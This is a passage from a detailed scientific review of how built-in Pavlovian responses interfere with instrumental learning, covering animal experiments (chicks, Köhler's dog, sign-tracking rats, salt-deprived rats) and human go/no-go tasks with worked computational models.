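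Dayan and colleagues count these chicks among the animals whose built-in responses defeat their instrumental learning. Hershberger thought instead that a chick selects what it wants to see, such as the cup looming larger, and that its legs then automatically do whatever normally reduces the distance. In his runway this correction increased the distance, which called for still more correction. On this view food has no special role, and a chick trying to escape from something should also fail. One chick did become afraid of the cup after it had struck the bird several times, and its attempts to flee failed too. A single chick is thin support, but the experiment had no group with a neutral object in place of food, so it can't rule the explanation out.

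### A dog at a fence and an agent in a maze

Nearby food can also stop an animal from taking a route it knows. In *The Mentality of Apes*, Köhler (1925) put a dog behind a wire fence and threw food over it. When the food landed some distance away, she immediately ran round the fence in a wide curve. When he repeated the test but dropped the food just outside the wire, she stayed where she was, pushing her nose against the fence. She had just run the detour, so she knew the way. Köhler thought the nearness and smell of the food had blocked the idea of going round.

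Köhler described one dog and varied where the food fell, but Dayan and colleagues retell this as a story about several dogs released at different distances from the fence. Köhler's account is a single observation, although his hens had similar trouble. Some kept running at the wire, and none managed a detour that first led away from the food.

Dayan and colleagues simulated an agent in a maze of 8 by 12 squares with an n-shaped fence to explore how such a pull could affect a whole route. On each move the agent goes one square up, down, left or right, or stays put if it hits the fence or the outer wall. Food lies just inside the fence and has a value of 1. The agent knows the maze and values each move at γ^T, where T is the number of steps it will take to reach the food if it makes that move and γ is 0.9. From ten steps away, a move towards the food is worth 0.9^10, or 0.35. A move in the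 wrong direction is worth 0.28, because the agent has to come back, which adds two steps. The agent chooses with the same kind of rule as the simulated pigeon. With the sharpness µ set to 40, it makes the better of these two moves about fourteen times as often as the worse one.

Next, they turned on a light elsewhere in the maze. The light had previously predicted food, so it attracts the agent, and they calculated the strength of this attraction in the same way as the value of moving towards the food. Each possible move then has the strength

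(1 − ω) × (its advantage for reaching the food) + ω × (its advantage for reaching the light)

where ω is again the weight of the built-in response. They raised ω in stages and, for every square, computed the probability that an agent starting there would visit the light before the food. At a low ω the agent nearly always goes to the food. At intermediate values the outcome depends on where it starts, and a region forms around the light from which the agent is likely to be drawn in. At a high ω that region covers almost the whole maze.

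A short calculation gives the rough size of the region. Suppose the food is F steps away in one direction and the light is L steps away in the opposite direction. The two pulls are in proportion to (1 − ω)γ^F and ωγ^L, and they balance when

F − L = ln((1 − ω)/ω) / ln(1/γ)

At ω = 0.3 the light wins only on squares at least about eight steps closer to it than to the food. At 0.4 being about four steps closer is enough, and at 0.5 the light wins wherever it is closer. At 0.6 it wins even on some squares where the food is three steps closer.

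Unlike the real attraction, the simulated one leads the agent round the fence to the light. Dayan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a more obvious rule would be to head straight for the target. With that change, the same arithmetic can fit the behaviour of Köhler's dog. If ω is 0.35 and the food is ten steps away in a straight line but twelve by the detour, the straight pull is 0.35 × 0.9^10, or 0.12, and the detour's is 0.65 × 0.9^12, or 0.18, so she goes round. If the food is one step away but ten by the detour, the straight pull rises to 0.32 and the detour's only to 0.23, so she stays at the wire. The distances and ω are invented, so this shows only that a single fixed weight could produce both of her reactions.

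### Why a good performance might decay

The agent in the maze knows everything from the start and learns nothing, so it can't get worse with practice as the pigs did. The pigs may have got worse because the coin became more attractive to them. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) proposes a model in which anything that regularly precedes food gains value, while inborn biases favour particular actions towards it. As the coin gains a value similar to that of food, the pig increasingly treats it as food. The model that Lesaint and colleagues applied to pigeons also attaches learned value to objects, and its planner runs throughout, so the intrusion can occur while the animal is still planning.

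Even a weak attraction to the coin can make the pig root, because each bout of rooting delays the food only slightly. Suppose carrying the coin straight to the bank is worth 1, a bout of rooting delays the food enough to reduce this to 0.9, and the coin's own value is close to 1. In the formula for the omission schedule, the learned preference for carrying is then 0.1 × (1 − ω), and the pull towards rooting is ω. Rooting becomes the likelier choice once ω exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. For the simulated pigeon, which loses the whole meal when it pecks, the threshold is 2/3. The pig faces the same choice after every bout, so the small delays can add up to ten minutes.

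Rising cue value would also explain why hunger made the rooting worse, since a hungrier pig values food more and so may value the coin more. The slow timing is harder to explain. With the learning rate used earlier for the rat's light, a cue reaches nearly nine-tenths of its full value after ten rewards. A much lower rate could spread this rise over weeks, but the pigs ran eagerly for the coins from the beginning, which suggests the coins already attracted them.

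A second explanation is that habits are more vulnerable than plans to built-in responses, as Dayan and colleagues suspect. They draw on an earlier theory by three of them, in which planning has the advantage early in training because it makes better use of limited experience, and habit takes over later because long calculations introduce errors. A planning pig would foresee that rooting delays its food, but a pig that carries coins out of habit has only a stored preference for carrying, which competes directly with its preference for rooting. The decline would then begin once practice had made carrying coins a habit.

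However, foreseeing a loss does not remove the pull toward food. A planner that supplied correct values to the simulated pigeon's formula would lose as much food as the pigeon did. For the hypothesis to hold, planning must also do something else, such as lower ω or exclude the harmful action. Dayan and colleagues say only that the harmful effects may be easier to eliminate when a planner represents them. Köhler's dog is a difficult case for them because its smooth run round a fence looks planned, yet nearby food stopped the dog from making it.

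Long practice also may not have made the pigs' work habitual. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) reviews many experiments in which extensive training did not produce habits, including one with rats trained on two actions for two different foods. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) describes five failed attempts to produce habits in people. The pigs had one job, which may have made a habit more likely, but nobody checked whether they would stop carrying coins if the food lost its value.

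Such a check would help separate the explanations. If a pig that has begun to root stops work when its food becomes worthless, it is still planning, and habit can't be the cause. Another test would be to pair coins with food many times before teaching the pig to carry them. The pig should then root from its first day at work if the coin's value is responsible, but begin well if habit is. Dayan and colleagues suggested disabling the brain regions that support planning or habit. In rats that have trained for a long time, inactivating the infralimbic cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, restores goal-directed control. By their hypothesis, inactivating it should also reduce the misbehaviour, but there is no reason to expect that if the coin's value is responsible. Nobody seems to have run any of these tests yet on an animal whose performance was decaying in this way.

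The closest evidence comes from experiments on how food cues affect lever pressing. In *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice*, Wiltgen, Sinclair and colleagues (2012) trained 23 mice to press levers for pellets. For one group, every press had the same chance of delivering a pellet, so pressing more brought more food, which tends to keep an action goal-directed. For the other group, a pellet became available about once a minute, so extra pressing gained little, which encourages habit. When the mice had eaten their fill of one kind of pellet, only the first group pressed less on the lever that delivered it. The experimenters then removed the levers and paired two sounds with food for eight days. When the levers were returned, but without food, the sounds increased pressing only in the habit group. After eight more days of pairing, the sounds increased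 pressing in both groups, but more in the habit group.

Both groups had heard the sounds paired with food equally often, so the result favours the view that cues affect habits more. But the sounds made the mice press more, whereas the coins distracted the pigs from their task. Each group also had only about eleven mice, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' warning about weak devaluation applies to the evidence that one group had formed a habit.

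Results in people don't fully match those in mice. In *Triggering Avoidance* (2017), extra practice strengthened a cue's effect on actions that shared its particular outcome, but not its general effect on other actions, which is where the mice had differed. Holmes, Marchand and Coutureau (2010), in *Pavlovian to instrumental transfer*, pooled many such experiments and found that a cue's influence depends on the order and amounts of Pavlovian and instrumental training. A working pig gets both at once, since each rewarded delivery is practice at carrying and another pairing of coin with food. Weeks of decline are therefore compatible with either explanation, or with both.

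## Rats that chase a cue, and rats that suddenly want salt

A coin's rising value could explain the pigs' decline only if something that predicts food also becomes attractive, which often doesn't happen in rats. Two rats can learn equally well that a lever predicts food, yet one will approach the lever while the other shows little interest in it.

### A lever and a food tray

The standard test is autoshaping with a lever in place of the pigeon's key. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011), Flagel, Clark and colleagues slid a lit lever out of the wall beside a food tray, withdrew it after eight seconds and immediately dropped a banana-flavoured pellet into the tray. They did this 25 times a session. The rat got the pellet whatever it did. Some rats, the sign-trackers, ran to the lever and handled it, and went to the tray only when the lever withdrew. Others,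 the goal-trackers, went straight to the tray when the lever appeared and kept putting their heads in. Rats that got levers and pellets at unrelated times learned neither response.

Dogs also differ in this way. Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, recall that in the 1930s Zener saw some dogs step towards a bell that announced food and then back up to eat, while others glanced at the bell and stared at the food pan.

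Researchers used to rank a batch of rats by their lever presses and divide it into thirds, which guaranteed some of each type in every batch. Meyer and colleagues replaced this with a score that any single rat can get, the average of three measures:

- response bias: (lever presses − tray entries) / (lever presses + tray entries)
- probability difference: the share of trials with a press minus the share with a tray entry
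- latency score: (average delay before entering the tray − average delay before pressing) / 8, where 8 is the number of seconds the lever stays out

Suppose a rat presses the lever 30 times and enters the tray 10 times, which gives a bias of 0.5. It presses on 24 of the 25 trials and enters the tray on 8, a difference in probability of 0.64. It takes two seconds to reach the lever and six to reach the tray, which gives a latency score of 0.5. Its score for the day is the average of the three, about 0.55. Meyer and colleagues average the scores from the fourth and fifth days and count a rat as a sign-tracker at 0.5 or above and a goal-tracker at −0.5 or below. Of 1,878 rats, 35% were sign-trackers, 30% were goal-trackers and 35% fell in between. They call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and the proportions vary between suppliers and even between batches from one supplier. But the scores cluster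 towards both ends, so the types aren't just divisions of a distribution with a single peak.

Goal-tracking may be a built-in response like sign-tracking, only with a different target. It isn't clear evidence of planning, because waiting at the tray brings the pellet no sooner than chewing the lever does. Sign-trackers will also work for the lever, which is better evidence that it means something extra to them. When poking its nose into a hole makes the lever appear briefly, without food, a sign-tracker pokes more than a goal-tracker does. In two data sets, the correlation between a rat's score and this extra poking was 0.62 and 0.64, so the score accounts for about two-fifths of the variation.

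### What dopamine does for each kind of rat

Flagel and colleagues used two lines of rats they had bred for their reaction to an unfamiliar place. Rats from the highly exploratory line nearly always sign-track, while those from the less exploratory line goal-track. Both lines learned their responses at the same rate. The experimenters used fine electrodes to measure dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine from the midbrain, in five rats of each line over six sessions.

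In the sign-trackers, dopamine release at the lever grew and release at the pellet shrank, as a prediction error should when a cue comes to predict reward. Release at the pellet never faded in the goal-trackers, though they clearly expected the pellet, since they were already at the tray. Eleven rats that had not been selectively bred, six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers, showed the same two patterns, so breeding had not created them.

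The experimenters then blocked dopamine receptors with the drug flupenthixol before each of the first seven sessions. While the drug was active, neither line responded much. Because the drug might have been stopping the rats from making a response they had learned, every rat got salt water instead before the eighth session. The 16 goal-trackers that had trained on the drug now went to the tray as readily as 10 that had never had it, which showed that they had learned while drugged. The 22 rats from the sign-tracking line still didn't approach the lever as the undrugged rats did, and they hadn't become goal-trackers either.

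One explanation comes from the model that Lesaint and colleagues applied to the pigeons. In that model, dopamine corresponds to the prediction error that trains the values of objects, and the planner learns without dopamine. Blocking dopamine should therefore stop the lever from gaining value, but a planning rat should still be able to work out that food is coming to the tray.

Later results complicate this division. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) tested drugs that each block one type of dopamine receptor. Rats needed both D1 and D2 receptors to learn to approach a lever, and D1 receptors to learn to approach the tray at the sound of a click. Flupenthixol blocks both types, so on this evidence it should have harmed the goal-trackers' learning too. The difference in cues and the unusual breeding of Flagel's rats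 may help explain the discrepancy. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues, in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, found that flupenthixol also stopped a cue from making rats approach the food more or work harder for it.

The claim that sign-tracking depends more heavily on dopamine has held up better than the claim that goal-tracking doesn't depend on it at all. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, cites experiments in which using light to silence midbrain dopamine neurons only while the cue was present disrupted the learning of sign-tracking but not of goal-tracking. But more dopamine doesn't simply produce more attraction. In a 2025 experiment that Jefferson describes for the University of Pittsburgh, extra dopamine at the moment of reward did not make sign-trackers learn faster. When the researchers stopped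 supplying it, the rats made no further progress for a few days, as if their usual reward had become disappointing.

### When the lever costs food, or the food loses its appeal

On an omission schedule, a rat loses the food pellet if it deflects the lever. Deflections then fall, but this can overstate what the rat has learned, because it can sniff or bite the lever without moving it far enough to register. Townsend and Smith therefore filmed their rats in 2025. Deflections fell about as much under omission as when the experimenters stopped giving food altogether. Under omission, however, the rats kept up many of their approaches to the lever, including sniffing and biting, whereas without food, sign-tracking of every kind declined.

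The rats had apparently found a way to keep most of the response while losing less food. A pigeon that pecks a harmless second key does much the same, except that the rat directs its harmless behaviour at the same object that makes it lose food. Experiments that count only deflections will overestimate how much consequences control the attraction.

Researchers can also make the food unappealing without changing its connection with the lever. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015), goal-trackers lost interest when the food lost its value, but sign-trackers kept approaching the lever. A 2025 experiment, *Dorsomedial Striatum (DMS) CB1R Signaling Promotes Pavlovian Devaluation Sensitivity*, found a weaker contrast. Among rats given an inactive injection, 15 goal-trackers and intermediates responded less when the food had lost its value (p = 0.029),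 and 15 sign-trackers showed a similar tendency that just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051). Dividing each test statistic by the square root of the group size gives standardized effects of about 0.72 and 0.55. With groups this small, these results are compatible with either a real difference between the types or no difference.

Both results help explain why sign-tracking interests addiction researchers, since a person who no longer enjoys a drug may still respond to the sight of it. According to Meyer and colleagues, sign-trackers are more likely than goal-trackers to approach a cue for cocaine, and they work harder for the drug and more readily resume seeking it after it becomes unavailable. *Beyond dopamine*, a 2026 review, still treats the division between sign- and goal-trackers as a well-established model of individual risk.

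The evidence is weaker for compulsive use. Pohořalá, Enkel and colleagues (2021), in *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior*, gave rats prolonged access to cocaine and found no relation between their tracking scores and how addicted they later appeared. Flagel and others objected that the conditions weren't the ones in which the two types usually differ most. In *Comment on Flagel et al*, Pohořalá's group partly accepted the point but denied that only a fixed set of tests should count. That seems fair, since a trait that predicts addiction only under selected conditions would be of limited use as a warning. *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* (2021) adds that in a large, genetically mixed sample, a rat's attraction to food cues only weakly predicted its attraction to cocaine cues.

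Comparisons between the selectively bred lines can also be misleading. According to *Differential acquisition of cocaine and heroin self-administration in a rat model* (2026), the exploring line has higher baseline dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, releases more dopamine in response to cocaine and has different numbers of opioid receptors. Any of these differences could affect drug-taking independently of the rat's interest in levers.

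### A lever that predicts disgusting salt

A sign-tracking rat is drawn to a lever that has always predicted something it wanted, so past reward can explain the attraction. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, removed that explanation by giving rats a bodily need they had never had and testing them with a lever that had predicted only something nasty.

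Twelve female rats each had a thin tube that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. When one lever came out of the wall with a sound, a squirt of 9% salt solution followed, which is about three times as salty as seawater and makes rats gape in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

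After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats one night with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate a severe lack of sodium. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state. The next day the salt lever came out again, but no salt followed. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, though they had hardly pressed it before. Over 80% of them also made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes pleasant. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever hardly changed, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

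The experimenters let the rats taste the strong salt again only after this. The rats now mostly showed signs of pleasure. The lever became no more attractive once salt followed it, so the change in its appeal was already complete before the rats tasted the salt again.

Nine of the twelve rats had earlier taken an ordinary lever-and-tray test, and those that had goal-tracked in it approached the salt lever just as the sign-trackers did. With so few rats, a moderate difference could have gone undetected, but a goal-tracker evidently can be drawn to a lever. In this experiment the liquid was delivered into the mouth, so the rats had no tray to approach instead.

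Five days later, when the rats had recovered their sodium balance, they were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test. This reversal is harder to interpret than the original one, because the rats could drink a weaker salt solution while they recovered and may have learned from it that salt was no longer so good.

All twelve rats went through the same sequence, and no separate group received dummy injections. The sugar lever and the unpaired lever partly make up for this, since a general rise in restlessness or interest in levers should have increased approaches to the unpaired one. Robinson and Berridge also mention that the rats may already have learned from the sugar lever to find levers attractive. That might have made the change easier, but it wouldn't explain why the rats chose the lever that predicted salt.

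### Why the lever's stored value cannot explain it

The update rule used for the hungry rat's light shows the difficulty. If the strong salt yields a reward of −1 and η is 0.2, the value v of the salt lever is practically −1 after 50 pairings. The injections change the rat's body but not v, because the rule updates v only after an outcome. When the lever first reappears, v is still −1, so under this rule the rat should back away.

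More trials without salt can't make the lever attractive either, because each has r = 0 and only moves v closer to zero. If salt did follow the lever and now yielded +1, v would go from −1 to −0.6, then −0.28 and −0.02, and turn positive only after a fourth taste, whereas the rats approached the lever before the first taste.

One might suppose that a strong need amplifies whatever the animal has learned. But multiplying −1 by a positive number makes it more negative, and the rats would then have fled the lever faster. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which Robinson and Berridge apply to their results, avoids this by adding a term to the learned value. In simplified form, the lever's present pull is

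r + log κ

where r is the learned value and κ represents the current state of the brain and body. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the pull stays at −1. If sodium loss raises κ to about 7.4, its natural logarithm is 2 and the pull becomes +1.

This gets the sign right, but it is incomplete. If the same κ applied to every lever, the unpaired lever's value would rise from 0 to 2 and the rats would have chased that lever too. Something has to restrict the change to the lever that predicts salt, and a stored number can't do that because it doesn't record which outcome the lever predicted. A lever that came before a bitter taste or a mild shock could have had the same value of −1.

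Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, therefore propose that the rat learns the identity of the outcome as well as its value. The salt lever brings to mind, or at least to the taste system, something of the saltiness that followed it. The brain then works out what that saltiness is worth in the body's present condition. A simple way to write the idea is

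value of the lever now = u(predicted outcome, state of the body)

The function u(taste, state) says how good a taste is in a given bodily state, and it can be fixed from birth. The rat learns which taste each lever predicts, while its body supplies the current state. If u(salt, enough sodium) is −1 and u(salt, too little sodium) is +1, the salt lever changes from repulsive to attractive as soon as the rat is short of sodium. The sugar lever keeps its value because it predicts a different taste.

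Dayan and Berridge call this evaluation model-based, since it relies on knowing what will happen next. It may require very little planning in the usual sense. Pavlov thought that a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory areas as the outcome, and such a link could be enough when a squirt of salt closely follows the lever. The animal still distinguishes the cue from the outcome. A hungry rat that has learned that another rat's appearance predicts food will approach and groom the other rat, but it won't try to eat it.

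The part that sets the value seems able to work without the cortex. Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment by Wirsig and Grill in which rats with their neocortex removed still changed their response to what they had learned about salt when they became short of sodium. Robinson and Berridge examined the brains of 21 further rats for Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. The salt lever and the need for sodium together produced far more Fos in the nucleus accumbens than the need alone. Fos also rose in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons and in parts of the prefrontal cortex, but the prefrontal rise shows only that the cortex took part in intact rats, not that it was necessary.

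Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that nobody had yet written a complete algorithm for the process. In their view, even the κ formula, which Berridge helped devise, describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it.

### A drive that does not have to retrain the learner

Sodium need changed what these rats wanted before they had acted on it or tasted the result, which a drive that works through reward alone could not do. The rats had avoided the lever because they knew it meant salt, and they now approached it for the same reason, without having to unlearn anything.

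The rats' drive for salt overrode their learned expectations. A planner that relied on its memories would have avoided the lever, because all its memories of strong salt were of something disgusting. Dayan and Berridge compare such a planner to someone searching a tree of possible futures in which no branch yet ends in "nice saltiness".

Experiments on learned actions partly support this picture. Robinson and Berridge cite work in which rats newly short of sodium did not pursue actions that had earned salt until they had tasted it in the new state. If that is right, the fixed evaluation affected the response to the cue before it affected the planner. But in other experiments, salt-hungry rats immediately pressed a lever distinctively linked with salt, or returned to a place where they had encountered it. Both cases combine a learned action with an attractive cue, so it's hard to tell which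 was responsible. The failures may also have another explanation. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested in 2005 that a planner may infer the new value immediately but with uncertainty. A habit with a more certain estimate would then control the animal until tasting the salt resolved that uncertainty.

The drive changed what the rats wanted, but it didn't guarantee that they would do something useful. They nibbled a metal lever that wasn't salty, and nibbling it had never produced salt. Outside a laboratory, approaching a cue for salt will more often lead to salt. Robinson and Berridge mention reports that Kenyan elephants, which chew salty rock in a volcanic cave, follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the cave.

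### Is salt a special case?

Food tastes better to a hungry person and warmth is more pleasant to a cold one. This effect of bodily need is called alliesthesia. In the 1980s, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates proposed that the appeal of cues for these things varies with need in the same way. Hunger usually makes a good thing better, but in the salt experiment a bad thing became good. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* suggests that this complete reversal may be unique to salt among foods. In that study, a salty taste pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level when the rats had enough sodium, and made the neurons fire strongly when the rats lacked it.

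An animal that runs out of sodium can die, and it may not have time to learn what it needs by trial and error. Evolution could therefore have built a dedicated connection between sodium loss and the taste of salt, with no equivalent for most other rewards. If so, the salt experiment would show that a fixed circuit can immediately revalue a learned cue, but not that drives in general do so.

Other researchers have tried to reproduce the effect with more ordinary learning models. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) gives a standard learner a drive that measures how far the body is from balance. In the simplest version of such a theory, reward is the reduction in that distance. If the ideal sodium level is 10 and a squirt of salt adds 3, a rat at 10 ends up 3 away from the ideal and gets a reward of −3. A rat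 at 4 goes from 6 away to 3 away and gets a reward of +3. The same rule therefore makes the taste good or bad depending on the rat's sodium level, without a separate κ.

This explains the rats' pleasure when they tasted the salt. On its own it doesn't explain why they approached the lever, since they hadn't yet received any salt and their sodium level hadn't changed. The learner would also have to predict the salt and apply the drive to its prediction, which is very close to what Dayan and Berridge propose. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) presents a model of the basal ganglia in which the body's state likewise alters the choice directly, and uses salt as its example. These theories mainly disagree about how the brain combines need with what it has learned, but all of them require more than a single stored value.

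A harder problem is that rats don't always change their response to a cue when the value of its outcome changes. The sign-trackers in the 2015 experiment kept approaching a lever whose food they no longer wanted, while both sign-trackers and goal-trackers reversed their response to the salt lever on its first appearance. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training may blur what a cue brings to mind, which they call defocusing. A rat may at first expect a particular pellet and later expect only something tasty. If the pellet then makes it ill, the cue can keep its value because the rat still likes "something tasty". They also think that a bodily need may change a cue's value more directly than an association with illness does, since illness adds a new memory that has to compete with many older, pleasant ones.

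Either idea would reconcile the two results, but so would a mixture of stored values and fresh evaluation. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), which compared dopamine release in hungry and sated rats, concludes that both kinds of mechanism govern this release. Experimenters could distinguish between the explanations by training rats on the salt lever for months before depleting their sodium. If long training makes the expected taste less precise or shifts control to a stored value, the rats should be slower to approach the lever. If sodium need affects the response to the cue through its own direct pathway, they should still approach the lever the first time it appears after depletion.

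## People who must hold back to win or act to avoid a loss

The sodium-starved rats had no better action available, so they lost nothing by going to the salt lever. People can lose money by following a similar impulse. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) designed a task in which people must sometimes do nothing to win a reward and sometimes act to avoid a loss.

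The 47 participants saw one of four abstract pictures at the start of each trial. A circle then appeared on the left or right of the screen, and they could press the key for that side within a second ("go") or press nothing ("no-go"). With two pictures they could win £1 or nothing, and with the other two they could lose £1 or nothing. In each pair, pressing was right for one picture and holding back for the other. The right choice led to the better outcome 80% of the time, and the wrong choice 20%. Participants knew that either choice could be right for a picture, but had to learn which by trial and error. They had 60 trials with each picture.

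A purely instrumental learner should find all four pictures equally easy. But people learned to press more readily to win than to avoid a loss, and the opposite was true of holding back. They were also better at pressing overall. *Frontal Theta Overrides Pavlovian Learning Biases* (Cavanagh, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar pattern in 34 people. Its task was harder, because the right choice led to the better outcome only 70% of the time and each picture appeared 40 times.

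| Picture | Right choice | Built-in response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to win | press | press | 88% |
| Go to avoid losing | press | hold back | 68% |
| No-go to avoid losing | hold back | hold back | 68% |
| No-go to win | hold back | press | 48% |

Accuracy on no-go-to-win varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Some people do much worse than chance, and *Action versus valence in decision making* (Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues, 2014) compares their situation to an omission schedule, in which a reward comes only if the response is withheld. In the 2012 task, someone who pressed every time the no-go-to-win picture appeared would win on about 12 of the 60 trials, compared with 48 for someone who never pressed.

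The share of people who fail to learn depends on the criterion and on practice. Half of Cavanagh's participants held back on fewer than 65% of the no-go-to-win trials in the second half of the session. In the 2012 experiment, 21 of the 47 participants missed a stricter standard of at least 60% correct overall and 80% in the second half for every picture. In *Interindividual differences in Pavlovian influence on learning are consistent*, Saeedpour, Hossein and colleagues (2023) gave the task online to 146 people. Two weeks later, 114 of them repeated it with new pictures, and at least a quarter still held back on no more than 21% of the no-go-to-win trials. The gap was smaller in a 2024 experiment with money and painful shocks, *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning*, where participants were correct on 81.1% of go-to-win trials and 65.1% of no-go-to-win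 trials.

People can hold back when they know the rule. According to the 2014 review, participants who get careful instructions and plenty of practice choose correctly on more than 95% of trials, whatever is at stake. The threat of a loss still slows their presses, so some of the built-in response survives.

### Three influences on a press

The standard model of this task gives each choice a strength:

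- for pressing, Q(go) + b + πV
- for holding back, Q(no-go)

Q(go) and Q(no-go) are the learned values of the two choices for the picture on the screen. The fixed bias b makes people press more often whatever the picture is, as they do from the first trials. V is the value of the picture itself, like v for the pigeon's light, and the weight π sets how strongly V affects pressing. A picture that has brought wins has a positive V, which encourages pressing, while one that has brought losses has a negative V, which discourages it. Unlike the pigeon's ω, π doesn't reduce the influence of the learned values.

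The probability of pressing is σ(strength of pressing − strength of holding back), with the same function σ as for the pigeons. The full model allows for a few random choices, which the example below leaves out. After each trial, the values of the chosen action and the picture each change by the rule used for the rat's light, with ε as the learning rate and ρr in place of r. The outcome r is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for neither, and ρ is how much an outcome matters to that person.

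Suppose a person has ε = 0.3, ρ = 7, b = 0.5 and π = 0.5, close to the averages Cavanagh and colleagues estimated for winning trials. When she first sees the no-go-to-win picture, every learned value is zero, so she presses with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. If she holds back and wins, Q(no-go) and V both rise to 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. The next time the picture appears, holding back has a strength of 2.1 and pressing has a strength of 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.55, so she presses with probability σ(−0.55), or 37%. Without the πV term, the same win would have cut her chance of pressing to 17%.

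If π were 1, the win would strengthen both choices equally, and her chance of pressing would stay at 62%. If π were above 1, winning by holding back would make her more likely to press. Some of Cavanagh's participants must have had weights above 1, because the weights averaged 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.77, and weights that can't be negative couldn't vary that much around that average if they were all 1 or less.

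An early lucky win can do more harm. If she presses on the first trial and wins, Q(go) and V both become 2.1, and her chance of pressing rises to 97%. The value of holding back stays at zero until she tries it. Guitart-Masip and colleagues suggested in 2012 that some people may get stuck this way.

In Cavanagh's version, holding back wins 70% of the time and pressing wins 30%, so the correct values at ρ = 7 are 4.9 and 2.1. Even a person who has learned these values would keep pressing on about 40% of no-go-to-win trials. This figure comes from the same calculation that found where the pigeon's behaviour settles, which applies here because V again depends on how often the person holds back.

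The πV term improved the model's fit to Cavanagh's data by 215 points on a scale where a difference above 20 counts as very strong evidence. It also explained the 2012 results better than the idea that people care more about wins than losses, or the reverse.

### Overriding the response

Cavanagh and colleagues looked for a sign that the brain lowers π. They used scalp electrodes to measure theta, a rhythm of four to eight cycles a second, over the middle of the frontal cortex. Earlier work had linked this rhythm to conflict and to the control of impulsive responses. People whose theta rose more for the two conflicting pictures, no-go-to-win and go-to-avoid-losing, showed less of the built-in bias (a correlation of −0.55).

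Theta also varied from trial to trial within each person. To test whether this mattered, the researchers let the weight on those two pictures vary with theta, replacing π with π + ψT. T is the strength of theta just after the picture appears, scaled from 0 to 1, and ψ is the size of its effect. On average π was 0.77 and ψ was −0.67, so the weight would fall from 0.77 when T is 0 to 0.10 when T is 1. Two other versions of the model, in which theta strengthened the learned values or shifted the balance between the two systems, fitted less well.

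This suggests that people who do well still feel the pull of the picture but suppress it when they notice a conflict. After the task, participants judged which picture in each pair was more rewarding. Those who had learned to hold back preferred the go-to-win picture to the no-go-to-win picture about as much as those who had not.

The recordings alone can't show that theta causes the suppression, and attempts to change the bias by stimulating the brain have had mixed results. *Emotional cues reduce Pavlovian interference in feedback-based go and nogo learning* cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a weak current over the side of the prefrontal cortex reduced the bias. In *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control*, a weak current strengthened it.

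The 2014 review by Guitart-Masip and colleagues reports that people who took levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine levels, showed less of the bias than people who took a placebo. Whether they stood to win or lose made less difference to how well they pressed and how well they held back. The opposite might have been expected, since blocking dopamine stops many rats from learning to approach a lever. When participants already knew the rules, levodopa made them press faster both to win and to avoid losses. Dopamine also supports working memory, which may help people learn the rules and resist the bias. The drug reaches the whole brain, so the result doesn't show where it acts.

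### When actions seem to make no difference

Theta may show when people override the built-in response, but it doesn't explain why they do so only sometimes. Dorfman and Gershman (2019) propose in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* that the brain gives more control to whichever system predicts reward better.

On their account, the Pavlovian system predicts reward from the picture alone, while the instrumental system predicts it from the picture and the action together. The instrumental system can learn everything the Pavlovian one can, and more. But it has to divide the same experience between more estimates, so its early estimates are more likely to reflect chance. If actions make no difference to reward, tracking them only adds error.

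The learner therefore estimates w, the probability that outcomes do not depend on actions, and uses it as the weight of the built-in response. To update w, it compares the two predictions after every trial. Let p be the chance of reward that the Pavlovian system predicted, and q the chance that the instrumental system predicted for the chosen action. The log-odds L = ln(w/(1 − w)) then change by

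- ln(p/q) after a reward
- ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) after no reward

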